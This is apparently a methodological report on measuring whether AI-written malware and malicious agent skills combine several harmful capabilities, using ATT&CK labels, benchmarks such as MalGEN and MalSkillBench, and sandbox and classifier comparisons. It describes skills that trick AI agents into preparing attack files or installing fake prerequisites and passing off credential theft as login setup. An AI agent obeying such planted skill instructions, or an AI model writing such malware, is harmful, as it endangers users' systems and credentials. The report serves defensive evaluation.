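# Measuring whether one AI-generated artifact combines several harmful capabilities

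## Why counting behaviours one by one misses combinations

One malicious program may only steal passwords, while another looks for valuable files, steals passwords, sends everything to a remote server and starts itself again after a reboot. Telling these apart matters more now that AI systems write such software. Check Point Research's *VoidLink* (2026) describes a malware framework that AI wrote almost entirely, probably under the direction of one person. Measuring combination means finding out which harmful functions occur together in the same piece of AI output, and how often. Researchers commonly summarise a collection of programs by giving the share that performs each function, but those shares don't show how often the same program performs several.

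Two hypothetical sets each contain 100 programs, which may perform up to four functions: finding files, stealing passwords, sending data out, and surviving a restart. In Set A, every program performs exactly one function, with 25 programs for each. In Set B, 25 programs perform all four functions and the other 75 do nothing harmful.

| | Set A | Set B |
|---|---|---|
| Programs that find files | 25 | 25 |
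| Programs that steal passwords | 25 | 25 |
| Programs that send data out | 25 | 25 |
| Programs that survive a restart | 25 | 25 |
| Average number of functions per program | 1 | 1 |
| Programs with at least one function | 100 | 25 |
| Programs with all four functions | 0 | 25 |

The first four rows are identical for both sets. The average number of functions per program is also the same, because each set contains 100 instances of a function across 100 programs. The share of programs with at least one function is four times as high in Set A, which makes Set A look worse. But if a complete attack means a program with all four functions, Set A contains none and Set B contains 25. An analyst can learn this only by examining each program individually.

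Each program in the example is an artifact, or sample, which is one finished output that an evaluator judges as a unit. A capability is a harmful function that an artifact can perform. MAEC's *Malware Capabilities*, part of a standard language for describing malware, uses the word similarly, for the high-level abilities of a malware instance. A label is the record that a detector or a person found a given capability in a given artifact. An evaluator counts only labels, which may not match the artifact's actual capabilities, since a detector may miss one that is present or report one that is absent.

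The marginal rate is the share of artifacts that show one capability, whatever else they show. It is 25% for each of the four capabilities in both sets. The joint rate is the share of artifacts that show two or more named capabilities together. For all four capabilities, it is 0% in Set A and 25% in Set B. Let x(i, j) equal 1 if program i carries the label for capability j, and 0 otherwise. The marginal rate of j is the average of x(i, j) over all programs. The joint rate of j and k is the average of the product x(i, j) · x(i, k), which equals 1 only when the same program carries both labels. Marginal rates alone are not enough to calculate a joint rate, because the labels must be multiplied for each program before averaging.

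Measuring joint rates requires multi-label data, in which one artifact can carry several labels. Some datasets list each artifact only under its main behaviour. If Set B were labelled this way, its 25 harmful programs would be split across four headings, perhaps six or seven under each, and every joint rate would be zero because no program could have two labels. Other researchers collect several labels per artifact but publish only the total for each label. *MalGEN* (Saha and Shukla, 2025) does this, and infers from single-capability rates that AI-written programs combine several capabilities.

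### Tactics and techniques in ATT&CK

Many studies take their labels from ATT&CK, a catalogue of attacker behaviour that MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, started in 2013. MITRE's *Frequently Asked Questions* defines a tactic as the "why" of an action and a technique as the "how". In the tactic called Credential Access, for example, the attacker wants account names and passwords. One technique for getting them, described in MITRE's *Credentials from Password Stores* (2020), is to search the places where a system or application keeps passwords, such as a password manager. Sub-techniques are narrower than techniques, and procedures are specific implementations seen in use. MITRE's *Updates* (2026) for October lists 15 tactics, 227 techniques and 479 sub-techniques for business networks. The four functions of the invented example fall under four tactics: Discovery, Credential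 Access, Exfiltration and Persistence.

A single action can receive several of these labels. MITRE gives the example of an attacker who uses PowerShell, the Windows scripting tool, to inject code into a Windows security process and copy passwords from its memory. This procedure gets three labels, for PowerShell, process injection and credential dumping, although the attacker had one aim and may have needed only one short script. A high label count can therefore mean that a program does many harmful things, or that it does one harmful thing in a way that matches many catalogue entries.

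ATT&CK tactics also have no fixed order, and an intrusion need not include all of them, because attackers change their goals as they go. The Cyber Kill Chain, a model from the defence company Lockheed Martin, instead divides an attack into ordered phases. A program with labels from five ATT&CK tactics therefore does not necessarily carry out five steps of an attack, and one with labels from only two may do everything its user needs.

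### Where an artifact begins and ends

An artifact can be a compiled program, a script, a chatbot's reply or an agent skill. A skill is a package of written instructions and scripts that an AI agent, such as the coding assistant Claude Code, loads to carry out a task. STIX, a standard format for sharing information about threats between security teams, defines an artifact more narrowly. In OASIS Open's *STIX v2.1* (2025), it is a string of bytes or a link to a file-like payload, a definition that fits a compiled program much better than a skill. *MalSkillBench* (Guo, Jia and colleagues, 2026) describes attacks in which the agent follows a skill's instructions to prepare a file, and a script in the same skill then uses that file to do the damage. Neither half has to look fully malicious, so an evaluator who scans the instructions and the scripts separately could get two nearly clean results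 from one harmful skill.

It is harder to tell where a program ends when it fetches or loads further code. MITRE lists BeaverTail, which steals logins from browsers and also downloads second-stage programs, and Attor, an espionage platform whose operators can add plug-ins to suit a particular target. VoidLink has more than 30 plug-ins for use after a break-in, according to Check Point Research's *AI Threat Landscape Digest* (2026). An evaluator could reasonably count VoidLink as a single artifact with a very long list of capabilities, or as a core program with a modest list plus some thirty separate artifacts.

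The joint rate can depend on whether a downloaded file counts as part of the program that downloads it. Suppose that each of the 25 harmful programs in Set B finds files and survives a restart by itself, then downloads a second file that steals passwords and sends data out. All 25 programs combine the four behaviours if the second file is counted, but none do if it is left out.

- If the evaluator judges only the original file, the marginal rates for stealing passwords and sending data out fall to zero, and so does the joint rate for all four capabilities.
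- If the evaluator treats the program and its download as one artifact, the joint rate is 25%, as before.
- If the evaluator logs the two files as separate artifacts, the collection grows to 125. Every marginal rate drops to 20%, and the joint rate for all four is zero.

The code and the danger to the victim are the same in all three cases. STIX lets an analyst log two objects separately and record the relationship between them, but a researcher who then counts labels object by object has to account for that relationship. Sometimes the test setup accidentally determines what gets logged. Analysts often run suspicious programs in a sandbox, an isolated machine that records what a program does, and if the sandbox has no network connection, the second file never arrives.

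Downloads are common enough to need explicit treatment. Of the 703 malicious skills that Guo and colleagues collected from public sources, 86.3% declared a fake prerequisite for the agent to install, which puts much of the harmful code outside the skill itself. Chatbot replies raise a similar difficulty without any download. A user who asks for the four functions in four successive messages may receive one function per reply, so that the whole conversation contains a combination that no single reply does. Either unit is defensible if the evaluator fixes the boundary before counting and applies it to every sample. Where a second part accounts for much of the harm, it makes sense to give the rate both ways.

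### Model, artifact and campaign

What a model can produce, what one of its outputs contains, and what an attacker does with many tools are different things, but people often use evidence about one to support a claim about another.

Suppose one model wrote Set A and another wrote Set B. Both models can evidently write code for each of the four functions. The second can also combine all four in one program, and a single success would have been enough to establish that. Set A does not establish that the first model lacks this ability, since its users may never have asked for a combined program. The joint rate in a particular set of outputs therefore depends on the requests behind them as well as on the model.

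The campaign is the level above the artifact. MITRE's *Campaigns* defines it as intrusion activity over a specific period with common targets and objectives. In campaign C0015, unidentified attackers used Bazar, Cobalt Strike, Conti and other tools in a five-day ransomware intrusion. Another campaign was named Frankenstein because the attackers pieced together several unrelated open-source components. A campaign can have every function it needs even if no single tool has them all. The same is true of an attacker who picks one program of each kind from Set A.

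ATT&CK mixes these levels on the same page, which makes them easy to confuse. Under Credentials from Password Stores, MITRE lists a program (Agent Tesla), a hacking group (APT33) and a campaign (a breach of Mexican government infrastructure in which the attackers had help from AI). MITRE's data format also allows a software entry to describe a whole family of related programs instead of one instance, so a long list of techniques may pool the functions of several versions. The listed techniques are those that public reports say the software has used or could use, so MITRE warns that the list is only a subset. A short list may only mean that few people have written about the program.

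Rahman and Williams (2022), in *Investigating co-occurrences of MITRE ATT&CK Techniques*, looked for techniques that tend to occur together in the records of 115 cybercrime groups and 484 pieces of malware. They wanted to help defenders, since an analyst who has found one technique in a network can look for the techniques that usually accompany it. Data on groups serve that purpose well, because a defender faces the whole group and all its tools, but they are weaker evidence about single artifacts. A group's entry lists the techniques reporters have linked to that group, possibly over many years, so two techniques in the same entry may never have been in the same file.

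Check Point Research's *AI Security Report 2026* (2026) describes AI doing hands-on work inside live intrusions and also building malware such as VoidLink, which runs to 88,000 lines. An AI agent operating an intrusion could link four simple tools into a full attack, and a count of capabilities per artifact would miss the combination. The report also notes that AI's involvement is often invisible in the finished artifact. Researchers know which model wrote the samples they generate themselves, but they often have to guess whether AI wrote the ones they collect from real attacks, which makes it hard to say how often AI-written programs in circulation combine functions.

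### What a claim of combination has to specify

A reader can do little with the precise-sounding statement "a quarter of these programs combine four harmful functions" until its author supplies more facts.

The number of behaviours counted in a program depends on the categories used. In April 2026, MITRE split the tactic Defense Evasion into two, Stealth and Defense Impairment (*Updates*, 2026). A program that both hides itself and disables security software used to count as having one tactic and now counts as having two, even though its code hasn't changed.

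Capability labels depend on the detector that assigned them. A detector that mistakes an ordinary directory listing for a search for valuable files will attribute that capability to many programs, including some harmless ones.

A joint rate needs a baseline before anyone can call it high. Two common functions will sometimes appear in the same program by chance, and harmless programs that the same model wrote may also receive several labels.

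If whoever generated Set B asked for all four functions in a quarter of the prompts, the 25% mostly reflects the prompts. It would be evidence that the model can follow such a request, but very weak evidence of what the model produces when nobody asks for a combination.

The harm added by combining four functions in one file depends partly on whether they form a chain, in which each uses the result of the one before. A program can steal passwords and send data out without ever sending the passwords. Set B is more worrying than Set A if its 25 programs work from end to end and their users could not have assembled the parts themselves. If the functions in Set B's programs do not connect, or if the attacker is willing to run four programs in a row, Set A may be just as dangerous.

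## What counts as one capability

Each program in Sets A and B had a definite number of functions because the example allowed only four possible functions. An evaluator of real programs has to choose a list of categories first, and the count depends on that list. One AI-written program has 18 capabilities if the evaluator counts ATT&CK's techniques and sub-techniques, but six if the evaluator counts its tactics.

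### One program, several totals

The program comes from MalGEN, a system in which AI agents plan, write and assemble malicious software from a short request. Saha and Shukla uploaded MalGEN's programs to VirusTotal, an online service that examines files with many security tools, and took the programs' ATT&CK labels from its behaviour reports. The June 2025 version of the paper lists these labels for individual programs, so readers can recount them.

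The paper lists 19 entries under six tactics for the first program. Scripting appears under both Execution and Defense Evasion, so there are 18 distinct identifiers. Five of those are sub-techniques whose parent technique is also in the list. For example, the program is labeled with both File Deletion and its parent, Indicator Removal. Merging every sub-technique into its parent leaves 13 techniques.

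| What the evaluator counts | First program | Second program |
|---|---|---|
| Entries as printed | 19 | 14 |
| Distinct identifiers | 18 | 11 |
| Parent techniques | 13 | 9 |
| Tactics as printed | 6 | 5 |
| Tactics after MITRE's April 2026 changes | 7 | 6 |

The paper gives 18 as the largest number of techniques in any of its samples, so it apparently counts sub-techniques separately from their parents.

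MITRE has deprecated one of the 13 parent techniques, *Scripting*, and advises using Command and Scripting Interpreter "where appropriate". Unlike a revoked entry, a deprecated one has no specific successor, so somebody has to look at the program again and decide whether the newer label fits. If it does, the total stays at 13. Otherwise it falls to 12.

These totals don't clearly show what a program could do to a victim. The first program has a label for only one of the four functions in the opening example, surviving a restart. It has a label for communicating over the web, but none for finding files, stealing passwords or sending stolen data out. The second program has labels for two of the four, surviving a restart and finding files, yet all its totals in the table are lower.

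### Where the extra labels come from

ATT&CK divides some kinds of behaviour much more finely than others. MITRE's *Enterprise Framework* (2023), a poster of the catalogue as of that April, lists 42 techniques under Defense Evasion and nine under Exfiltration. In MITRE's list for the new Stealth tactic, Obfuscated Files or Information has 18 sub-techniques and Debugger Evasion has none. A program that compresses its files, encrypts them and pads them with junk can therefore get three labels for being hard to read, while one that checks in three different ways for a debugger, a tool analysts use to step through code, gets only one. Ranking programs by their number of labels thus partly ranks them by how finely MITRE has divided the things they do.

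Listing a parent technique next to its own sub-technique raises the count and creates a spurious combination without adding information. File Deletion, for example, is by definition a kind of Indicator Removal, so an evaluator who calculates joint rates from such lists will find that every program with File Deletion also has Indicator Removal. The MalGEN lists are also inconsistent about including parents. Web Protocols appears in the first program's list without its parent, Application Layer Protocol, while the other five sub-techniques appear with theirs.

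Some techniques belong to several tactics because attackers can use the same action for different reasons. The second MalGEN program creates a background service on Linux. Saha and Shukla list this under both Persistence, because a service can start again whenever the machine does, and Privilege Escalation, because a service may run with higher permissions than the program that created it. The second program has no other Privilege Escalation labels, so it would have four tactics instead of five if the service counted only under Persistence. The first program creates the same kind of service, but the paper lists it only under Persistence. Listing it under Privilege Escalation too would raise the program's entries from 19 to 21 but wouldn't change its number of tactics, because it already has other Privilege Escalation labels.

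Overlap is hardest to spot between categories that have different names but nearly imply each other. A program that carries an encrypted payload has to decrypt it before running it. ATT&CK has one technique for hiding the payload and another, Deobfuscate/Decode Files or Information, for recovering it. In the earlier notation, if every program with label j must also have label k, then x(i, j) · x(i, k) always equals x(i, j), and the joint rate of the pair is the marginal rate of j. If 20 programs in 100 carry encrypted payloads, 20% will show this "combination", although each programmer made only one decision. Some overlaps are looser. Padding a file with junk also counts as obfuscation, but the program then has nothing to decode.

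MITRE's *File and Directory Permissions Modification* (2020) describes a looser dependence, in which changing a file's permissions "may be a required step for many techniques", including some ways of surviving a restart. Both MalGEN programs have this label and the one for creating a service. The labels don't show whether the permission change was a separate harmful function or part of setting up the service.

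### How an unchanged program gained a tactic

MITRE split Defense Evasion into Stealth and Defense Impairment in version 19 of ATT&CK, released on 28 April 2026. That version's catalogue for business networks had 15 tactics, 222 techniques and 475 sub-techniques. The October release added five techniques and four sub-techniques but did not change the tactics.

MITRE defines Stealth, one of the two new tactics, as trying to pass for normal activity while leaving the victim's security systems intact. The other, Defense Impairment, covers direct interference with those systems, such as switching off antivirus software or changing firewall rules. Elastic's *Remap detection rules to MITRE ATT&CK v19*, a guide for users of the company's security software, describes this as a split by the attacker's intent. Defense Evasion's size may also have been a reason for the split. D3 Security's *MITRE ATT&CK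 v19 Drops April 28* (2026) calls it the framework's most bloated tactic and points out that attackers' behaviour did not change on the day of the release.

The first MalGEN program had six parent techniques under Defense Evasion. One, Scripting, is deprecated. Four others (obfuscating files, disguising them, removing traces and hiding files) are now under Stealth. MITRE now lists the sixth, changing file permissions, under Defense Impairment. If the programs' other labels keep their old tactics, replacing Defense Evasion with these two tactics raises the first program's count from six tactics to seven and the second's from five to six.

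This extra tactic is weak evidence of any extra danger. Many of MITRE's examples of the technique are programs that mark a file as executable, which is a routine step before running a new file on Linux and macOS. The label alone does not show which permissions the MalGEN programs changed. If they only made a file executable, they received a label for breaking security mechanisms because of a step that ordinary installers also take.

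The new boundary also separates similar actions. Clearing the Windows event logs is now Defense Impairment, while clearing the history of commands that a user has typed is Stealth. MITRE used to keep both under Indicator Removal, so a program that does both now counts as using two parent techniques and two tactics instead of one of each. The division is not fully consistent, because MITRE's *Indicator Removal* (2017), which belongs only to Stealth, still includes an example of the hacking group APT5 clearing log files from a VPN.

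Positive Technologies' *MITRE has released the scheduled ATT&CK Matrix v19 update* (2026) reports that some techniques appear in both new tactics. A single action using one of these techniques would add two tactics to a program's total. No technique in the two MalGEN lists appears in both tactics, so this overlap does not explain the rise in their counts.

Combining old and new data can also cause errors because MITRE reused an identifier. TA0005 used to mean Defense Evasion and now means Stealth, while Defense Impairment has the new number TA0112. Elastic warns that a search for TA0005 can return both old Defense Evasion alerts and new Stealth alerts. A researcher who matched the first MalGEN program to the current catalogue by tactic number would still count six tactics and would read the permission change as Stealth, although MITRE no longer lists it under TA0005. Elastic also notes that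 some Defense Evasion techniques moved to Execution, Lateral Movement or Privilege Escalation rather than to Stealth or Defense Impairment, so no fixed rule can convert an old total to a new one.

### A catalogue for code instead of attackers

ATT&CK describes whole intrusions, and some of its tactics make little sense for a single program. MITRE defines Reconnaissance as gathering information to plan future operations, and Resource Development as establishing the resources to support them. Attackers usually do both before any malicious program reaches the victim. Few programs could ever have all 15 tactics, so saying that a program has six out of 15 understates how much of the relevant range it covers.

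MITRE also developed the Malware Behavior Catalog for people who analyse malicious code. Its structure resembles ATT&CK's, with objectives in place of tactics, behaviours in place of techniques, and methods for more specific ways of carrying out a behaviour. One objective covers hindering an analyst who reads the code, and another covers hindering one who watches it run. The catalog also has a lower layer of micro-behaviours, such as writing a file or opening a network connection. These are not necessarily malicious, so an analyst can record them without claiming that the code is harmful.

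This makes the Malware Behavior Catalog a better fit for counting functions in single artifacts, but it has several of the same faults. An evaluator can count both a behaviour and its method, and one behaviour can serve several objectives. Counting micro-behaviours would make totals much less meaningful, because they include actions such as writing files, which nearly every useful program does. An evaluator who uses this catalogue should keep micro-behaviours as supporting evidence and count only the level above.

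### Actions and purposes

A backup program lists a user's files, encrypts them, sends them to a remote server and starts again after a reboot. Ransomware that steals files before locking them does the same four things. A remote-support tool and a remote-access trojan both let someone at another computer take control. The harmful and harmless versions can have very similar code, but they differ in whether the owner agreed, who holds the encryption key and where the data goes.

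Analysts can label actions more consistently than purposes, because they can check whether a program encrypted a file, for example. Purpose labels are closer to what evaluators of harm want to know, but assigning them requires judging what the program is for. MITRE's *CAR-2019-07-001*, a detection rule for changes to access permissions, notes that attackers make these changes for different reasons. They may want to stop others from altering a file or to open it to users with fewer rights. ATT&CK combines both kinds of label, since a technique names an action and its tactic gives a reason. When a tool detects an action and fills in the tactic from the catalogue, the reason it reports is an assumption.

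A joint rate can change considerably depending on whether the labels describe actions or harmful purposes. Suppose a model writes 100 programs, including ten legitimate backup tools and five pieces of ransomware that also steal files. If the labels describe actions, 15% of the programs combine listing, encrypting and sending files. If they describe harmful purposes, the joint rate is 5%. Only the 5% is a rate of harmful combinations, because the 15% includes the backup tools.

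Some labels in the MalGEN lists may describe harmless actions. Saha and Shukla packaged their Python scripts into stand-alone programs with tools that bundle in the libraries a script needs. Both listed programs have the label Shared Modules, which concerns loading code libraries. A harmless script packaged the same way might well receive this label too.

The same ambiguity affects agent skills. Guo and colleagues observe that scanners based on language models often flag harmless skills because these legitimately install helpers, run commands or ask for access tokens. Attackers exploit this by presenting credential theft as login setup, or file collection as giving the agent context. Guo and colleagues conclude that the evidence of malice usually lies in whether the skill's advertised task justifies what it does. This is a sensible test for a purpose label, but two careful people can apply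 it to the same skill and disagree.

When researchers generate the programs themselves, the prompt can help establish what an action is for. A request for ransomware leaves little doubt about the purpose of any encryption in the result. But the prompt shows only what the user wanted, and the model may have written something else or left the function out. Evaluators can avoid this problem by recording the action and its purpose separately, each with its own evidence. This takes longer, but readers can then calculate the joint rate under either definition.

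### When every sample has one behaviour

Combinations can't be counted in a dataset that allows only one label per sample, such as the relabelled Set B or MalSkillBench. Guo and colleagues define a malicious skill in MalSkillBench by its attack vector (whether the attack is in the code, the instructions or both), the way the attacker inserted it, and one of 15 malicious behaviours, such as Credential Theft, Persistence or Ransomware.

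The definition also includes a set of expected observable behaviours, which are used to test generated skills rather than to list their capabilities. For attacks in code, these behaviours are traces such as the internet domains, file paths and commands that should appear when the skill runs. A generated skill passes if at least one expected behaviour occurs, so passing does not show that the others occurred.

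The paper's numbers show roughly how much the single label leaves out. Of the 703 skills that Guo and colleagues collected from public sources, 609 are labeled Malware Delivery and 33 are labeled Credential Theft. But 247 of the 703 target cryptocurrency, and over half of those (at least 124) harvest keys or credentials directly, nearly four times as many as are labeled Credential Theft.

These figures also give a minimum for the number of hidden combinations. Only 94 of the 703 skills have a label other than Malware Delivery. Even if all 94 harvested keys or credentials, the other 30 of the 124 skills that do so would be labelled Malware Delivery. So at least 30 skills, or about 4% of the collection, have both functions, while the joint rate calculated from the labels is zero. The real number is probably much higher, since the 94 include skills for quite different attacks, such as changing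 an agent's goals.

Guo and colleagues themselves call Malware Delivery a delivery frame, not a capability. In most skills with this label, the damage comes from the fake prerequisite that the agent installs. The label describes how the harmful code arrives, and because there is room for only one label, a reviewer can't also record what the code does.

One label per sample is reasonable for the benchmark's main purpose of finding which kinds of attack each detector misses, and it makes it easier to produce similar numbers of samples of each kind. The labels become misleading only when someone treats the absence of a second label as evidence that the skill has no second function. Statistical analysis can't recover the missing labels, so someone has to examine the skills again. Guo and colleagues did something similar with the malicious packages and prompts from which they built their generated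 skills. They asked a language model to assign every category that fitted each package or prompt and to cite evidence for each category.

### Making counts comparable

The simplest precaution is to fix one version of the catalogue and name it, because a paper's date doesn't reliably show which version was used. The June 2025 version of the MalGEN paper appeared while ATT&CK v17.1 was current (April to October 2025, according to MITRE's *Version History*). But its labels came from VirusTotal's tools, and the deprecated Scripting entry suggests that at least one of those tools was using an older version. Bergeron and Robbins (2025), in *Get in Sync with ATT&CK and CTID*, note that tools built on ATT&CK usually stay tied to the version they started with, while MITRE updates the catalogue twice a year. Researchers who fix a version for a long-running study must therefore either keep using ageing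 categories or relabel their old samples.

An evaluator should also count at only one level. Parent techniques are a reasonable default because they avoid counting both a parent and its sub-techniques, without reducing capabilities to a few broad aims. The choice of level affects joint rates as well as totals. Both MalGEN programs combine Persistence with some form of Discovery, so the joint rate for this pair of tactics is 100%. Only the second program combines Persistence with File and Directory Discovery, so that joint rate is 50%. Two programs are too few to support a general claim about rates, but the level of counting affects larger samples in the same way. Broader categories make combinations look more common, while narrower ones can make them look rarer by separating programs that do much the same thing.

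Merging categories that imply each other removes many spurious pairs, but the evaluator has to decide which ones to merge. Encrypting a payload and decrypting it at run time are good candidates. Changing permissions and creating a service are less clear, because a program can easily do one without the other. Merging too much removes real combinations along with the spurious ones. The evaluator should set the merging rules before anyone sees the results, because otherwise they could choose the rules that give the most striking joint rate.

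The most helpful step is to publish the full mapping from the evidence in each artifact to its labels, and from those labels to the categories in the final count. The MalGEN programs could be recounted only because the paper printed the list of labels for each program. If it had also printed the underlying evidence, readers could have checked what the permission changes were for. Publishing takes work, and detailed evidence from malicious code may need editing so that it does not help attackers. Publishing only the labels for each sample is much less likely to help attackers and still lets anyone recalculate the joint rates.

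Even with fixed categories, two people may label the same program differently. When each sample has one label, they either agree or disagree. When each has a set of labels, some disagreements are much smaller than others. In 2006 the computational linguist Rebecca Passonneau proposed a measure for this situation called MASI, short for Measuring Agreement on Set-valued Items. For two annotators' label sets A and B, the agreement score is

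MASI(A, B) = (|A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|) × M

The fraction is the number of labels in both sets divided by the number in either. M is 1 if the sets are identical, 2/3 if one contains the other, 1/3 if they overlap but each has a label the other lacks, and 0 if they share no labels. The MASI distance is 1 minus the product of the fraction and M.

Suppose one annotator decides that a program finds files, steals passwords and sends data out, and another records only the first two functions. They share two of three labels, and one set contains the other, so the score is 2/3 × 2/3, or about 0.44, and the distance is about 0.56. If the second annotator had also recorded surviving a restart, the two would share two of four labels and each would have one that the other lacked, so the score would fall to 1/2 × 1/3, or about 0.17. The multiplier M lowers the score less for an omission than for a conflict.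 When both annotators find nothing harmful, which will happen often with harmless programs, the fraction of shared labels is 0/0, so the evaluator has to set the distance to zero by convention.

To measure agreement across a whole collection, researchers can use the MASI distance in Krippendorff's alpha, a standard statistic. Alpha is calculated by dividing the average distance between annotators on the same sample by the average distance expected if their label sets were matched at random, then subtracting the result from 1. It is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for agreement no better than chance. Duplicate categories also distort alpha. If one annotator records Indicator Removal and File Deletion while the other records only File Deletion, their distance is 2/3, although they saw the same behaviour. Replacing both labels with the parent technique, Indicator Removal, reduces the distance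 to zero, so the evaluator should choose which level of category to use before measuring agreement.

Annotators should also choose their labels independently. In MalSkillBench, two experienced reviewers agreed on all 300 generated skills they checked, but they were judging whether a label already attached to each skill was correct. Agreeing on that is easier than agreeing on a full set of functions chosen from scratch. For the skills from public sources, the reviewers assigned the labels themselves, and Guo and colleagues had them discuss disagreements until they agreed. Discussion can improve the final labels, but the initial disagreements are also useful because they show which capabilities people find hard to tell apart. A single alpha for the whole collection hides this, so it helps to report agreement for each capability too.

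## How several functions are detected in one sample

Labelling programs by hand is slow. Ryan, Ifti and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Malicious Logic*, spent 75 to 120 minutes labelling each malicious package from PyPI, the main public library of Python code. They labelled a random 370 of the roughly 9,500 packages available, because labelling all of them would have taken one person at least 1,488 working days. Most researchers therefore use an automatic extractor. An extractor is any tool, model or procedure, including a person using a checklist, that takes an artifact and returns its capability labels.

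In the PyPI study, the first author read the code, described the malicious parts in plain words, and sorted the descriptions into 47 indicators such as Data Exfiltration and Shell Command Execution. This produced 2,962 labelled places in the code. A second author independently labelled 37 of the packages, and the two had to agree on whether each indicator was present and where. The labels for most of the other packages depend on one person's judgement.

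Trained people often disagree about such labels. In *Evaluating Open-Source LLMs for Multi-Label ATT&CK Technique Classification on CTI Reports* (Ryan, Noor and colleagues, 2026), annotators matched sentences from cyberattack reports to 114 ATT&CK techniques. Their agreement was 0.68 on the kappa scale, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Annotators may well agree less when they start from code, because they first have to work out the behaviour that the report sentences already described.

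It is especially hard for a person to establish that a program lacks a function. Saxe, Turner and Blokhin (2016), in *CrowdSource*, took apart 1,457 malicious programs by hand and recorded which of 14 capabilities each one had. They recorded no absences, because checking that a program never does something is often intractable. For negative examples, they used 377 harmless Windows programs whose documentation they could consult. A blank in a hand-labelled dataset may therefore mean only that nobody found the function, so the share of programs found to combine several functions is likely to be too low.

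### Rules over code

The best-known rule-based extractor is capa, an open-source tool from the Google-owned security company Mandiant. It uses static analysis, which examines a program without running it. According to Google Cloud, a code analysis engine first extracts low-level features from the file, such as text strings, machine instructions and the order in which parts of the code can run. A logic engine then finds combinations of features that match a rule, such as the rule for code that creates a network connection point. The output lists the program's capabilities, many with ATT&CK techniques attached, and shows where in the file each match occurred, so an analyst can check any label quickly.

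Narrow rules make few false reports but miss many functions. *DEEPCAPA* (Vasan, Aghakhani and colleagues, 2024) tested capa on 12 ATT&CK techniques. Every label capa gave was correct, but it found only 12.54% of the labels in the reference data. This share varied by technique, from 1.63% for removing traces to 49.54% for obfuscation. If capa's misses were independent, it would find both functions in about 1.6% of two-function programs.

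Many of capa's misses come from packed programs, whose real code is compressed or encrypted until they run. capa also reads only some file formats. In *Survey and Analysis on ATT&CK Mapping Function of Online Sandbox*, Fujii, Yamagishi and Yamauchi (2022) obtained 11,973 malicious files and got capa labels for 3,918 of them. When researchers bundle AI-written Python scripts into stand-alone programs, as Saha and Shukla did for MalGEN, capa may describe the bundle's loader instead of the script inside.

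Intezer's *Teaching Capa New Tricks* notes that Linux malware sometimes includes the libraries it uses in the same file. A rule may then match a library function that the malware never calls, and add a label for it.

### Recording what a program does

In dynamic analysis, a sandbox runs a program and records the files it touches, the processes it starts and the connections it tries to make. Rules then match the recorded events to ATT&CK techniques. MITRE describes many techniques without giving an exact detection rule or threshold, so each sandbox vendor has to write its own.

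Fujii and colleagues compared reports from three online sandboxes on 1,012 malicious files that all three had analysed. For each file, they divided the number of techniques that all three sandboxes reported by the number that at least one reported. The average ratio was 0.042. Even for pairs of sandboxes, it was only between 0.08 and 0.15. The table gives the number of these files that received each of four labels.

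| Technique | JoeSandbox | Hybrid Analysis | Hatching Triage |
|---|---|---|---|
| System Information Discovery | 991 | 207 | 413 |
| Process Injection | 938 | 598 | 0 |
| Obfuscated Files or Information | 863 | 7 | 0 |
| Software Packing | 769 | 669 | 0 |

The sandboxes disagree just as much about how often two functions occur in the same file. The first two rows show this, where Process Injection means running code inside another program's process. In JoeSandbox, at least 917 of the 1,012 files (about 91%) must have both labels, because the two label counts, 991 and 938, add up to 917 more than the number of files. In Hybrid Analysis, at most 207 files (about 20%) can have both, and in Hatching Triage none do.

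Some of the disagreement comes from whether the tools report techniques or sub-techniques. Software Packing is a sub-technique of Obfuscated Files or Information, and Hybrid Analysis usually reported only the sub-technique, so merging sub-techniques into their parents would bring it much closer to JoeSandbox on this point. Hybrid Analysis also ran every file on Windows 7, while the other two used Windows 10 for nearly all of them. Old versions of ATT&CK don't explain the disagreement, because Fujii and colleagues converted all the labels to version 9 first. The reports date from 2021 and the products have probably changed since, but vendors still have to write their own rules.

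Different sandboxes also miss some of the same techniques. Across 26,078 reports, none of the three reported any technique for Reconnaissance or Resource Development, which attackers normally complete before the program runs. Together they reported only two of the 17 Exfiltration techniques and sub-techniques. Fujii and colleagues suggest that some malware stops early because it has detected the sandbox or because the attacker's server has shut down. Saha and Shukla ran MalGEN's programs in sandboxes with no network connection. This is a sensible safety measure, but a program waiting for a server's reply may never reach its later functions.

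### Trained classifiers

Researchers can train a multi-label classifier on labeled samples instead of writing rules. The input is often a sequence of API calls, the requests a program makes to the operating system. The classifier outputs a yes or no for each capability.

Vasan and colleagues built one such system, DeepCapa, to detect 29 ATT&CK techniques. It runs a program in a sandbox and saves copies of the program's memory at important moments, such as when the program unpacks new code. From these copies it reconstructs the paths the code could follow, including paths it did not take in the sandbox. It samples 350 short sequences of API calls from those paths, and a neural network uses them to decide separately whether each technique is present. DeepCapa found 93.76% of the labels in the test data, and 95.80% of the labels it gave were correct.

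The precision is higher than it would be in most collections, because half of the test samples for each technique had it. The two figures imply that the classifier wrongly labelled about 4% of the samples that lacked a technique. If only one sample in 20 had the technique, the same error rates would give a precision of about 55%. The dataset also had no harmless programs. If harmless programs received false labels at the same 4% rate, independently for each of the 29 techniques, about a third of them would appear to combine two or more techniques.

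MalXCap, a classifier that Saha and Shukla use on MalGEN's programs, assigns up to 12 capabilities from patterns in recorded API calls. Its developers tested it in 2023 on about 8,000 malicious samples and reported 97.02% accuracy and a Hamming loss of 0.0025. Hamming loss is the share of individual yes-or-no decisions that are wrong. If the 12 decisions for each sample were independent, a loss of 0.0025 would mean that all 12 were correct in 97.04% of samples, so the accuracy figure probably refers to complete sets. If so, MalXCap identified combinations very accurately, but the samples were ordinary malware, and programs written by AI may use different patterns.

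The way a classifier handles several labels can create associations between the capabilities it reports. The simplest design trains a separate model for each capability. In a classifier chain, each model also receives the predictions of the models before it, so if password theft and data exfiltration usually occurred together in the training data, predicting the first makes the chain more likely to predict the second. Another design treats every set of labels as a separate category and can't return a set that was absent from the training data. The last two designs can improve accuracy on familiar malware, but they are poor choices for finding out whether AI-written programs combine functions in new ways, because their results partly reflect the combinations in the training data.

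Even separate models can learn which functions appeared together in earlier malware. Vasan and colleagues found that DeepCapa sometimes assigned a technique's label because it recognised a malware family that commonly used the technique. A new program that resembles the family could then receive several of the family's labels even if it lacks those functions.

Training labels also contain errors. Carpenter and Luo (2023), in *Behavioural Reports of Multi-Stage Malware*, recorded API calls in a sandbox but took the labels from categories that antivirus products had assigned. They acknowledge that such automatic labels are the weakest kind, but used them because experts would have cost too much. A model trained on this data learns to predict the antivirus products' categories, which may not match what each program did in the sandbox. Carpenter and Luo also cut each recording to 512 calls, although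 some had more than 700,000, so the input can easily miss a function that starts late.
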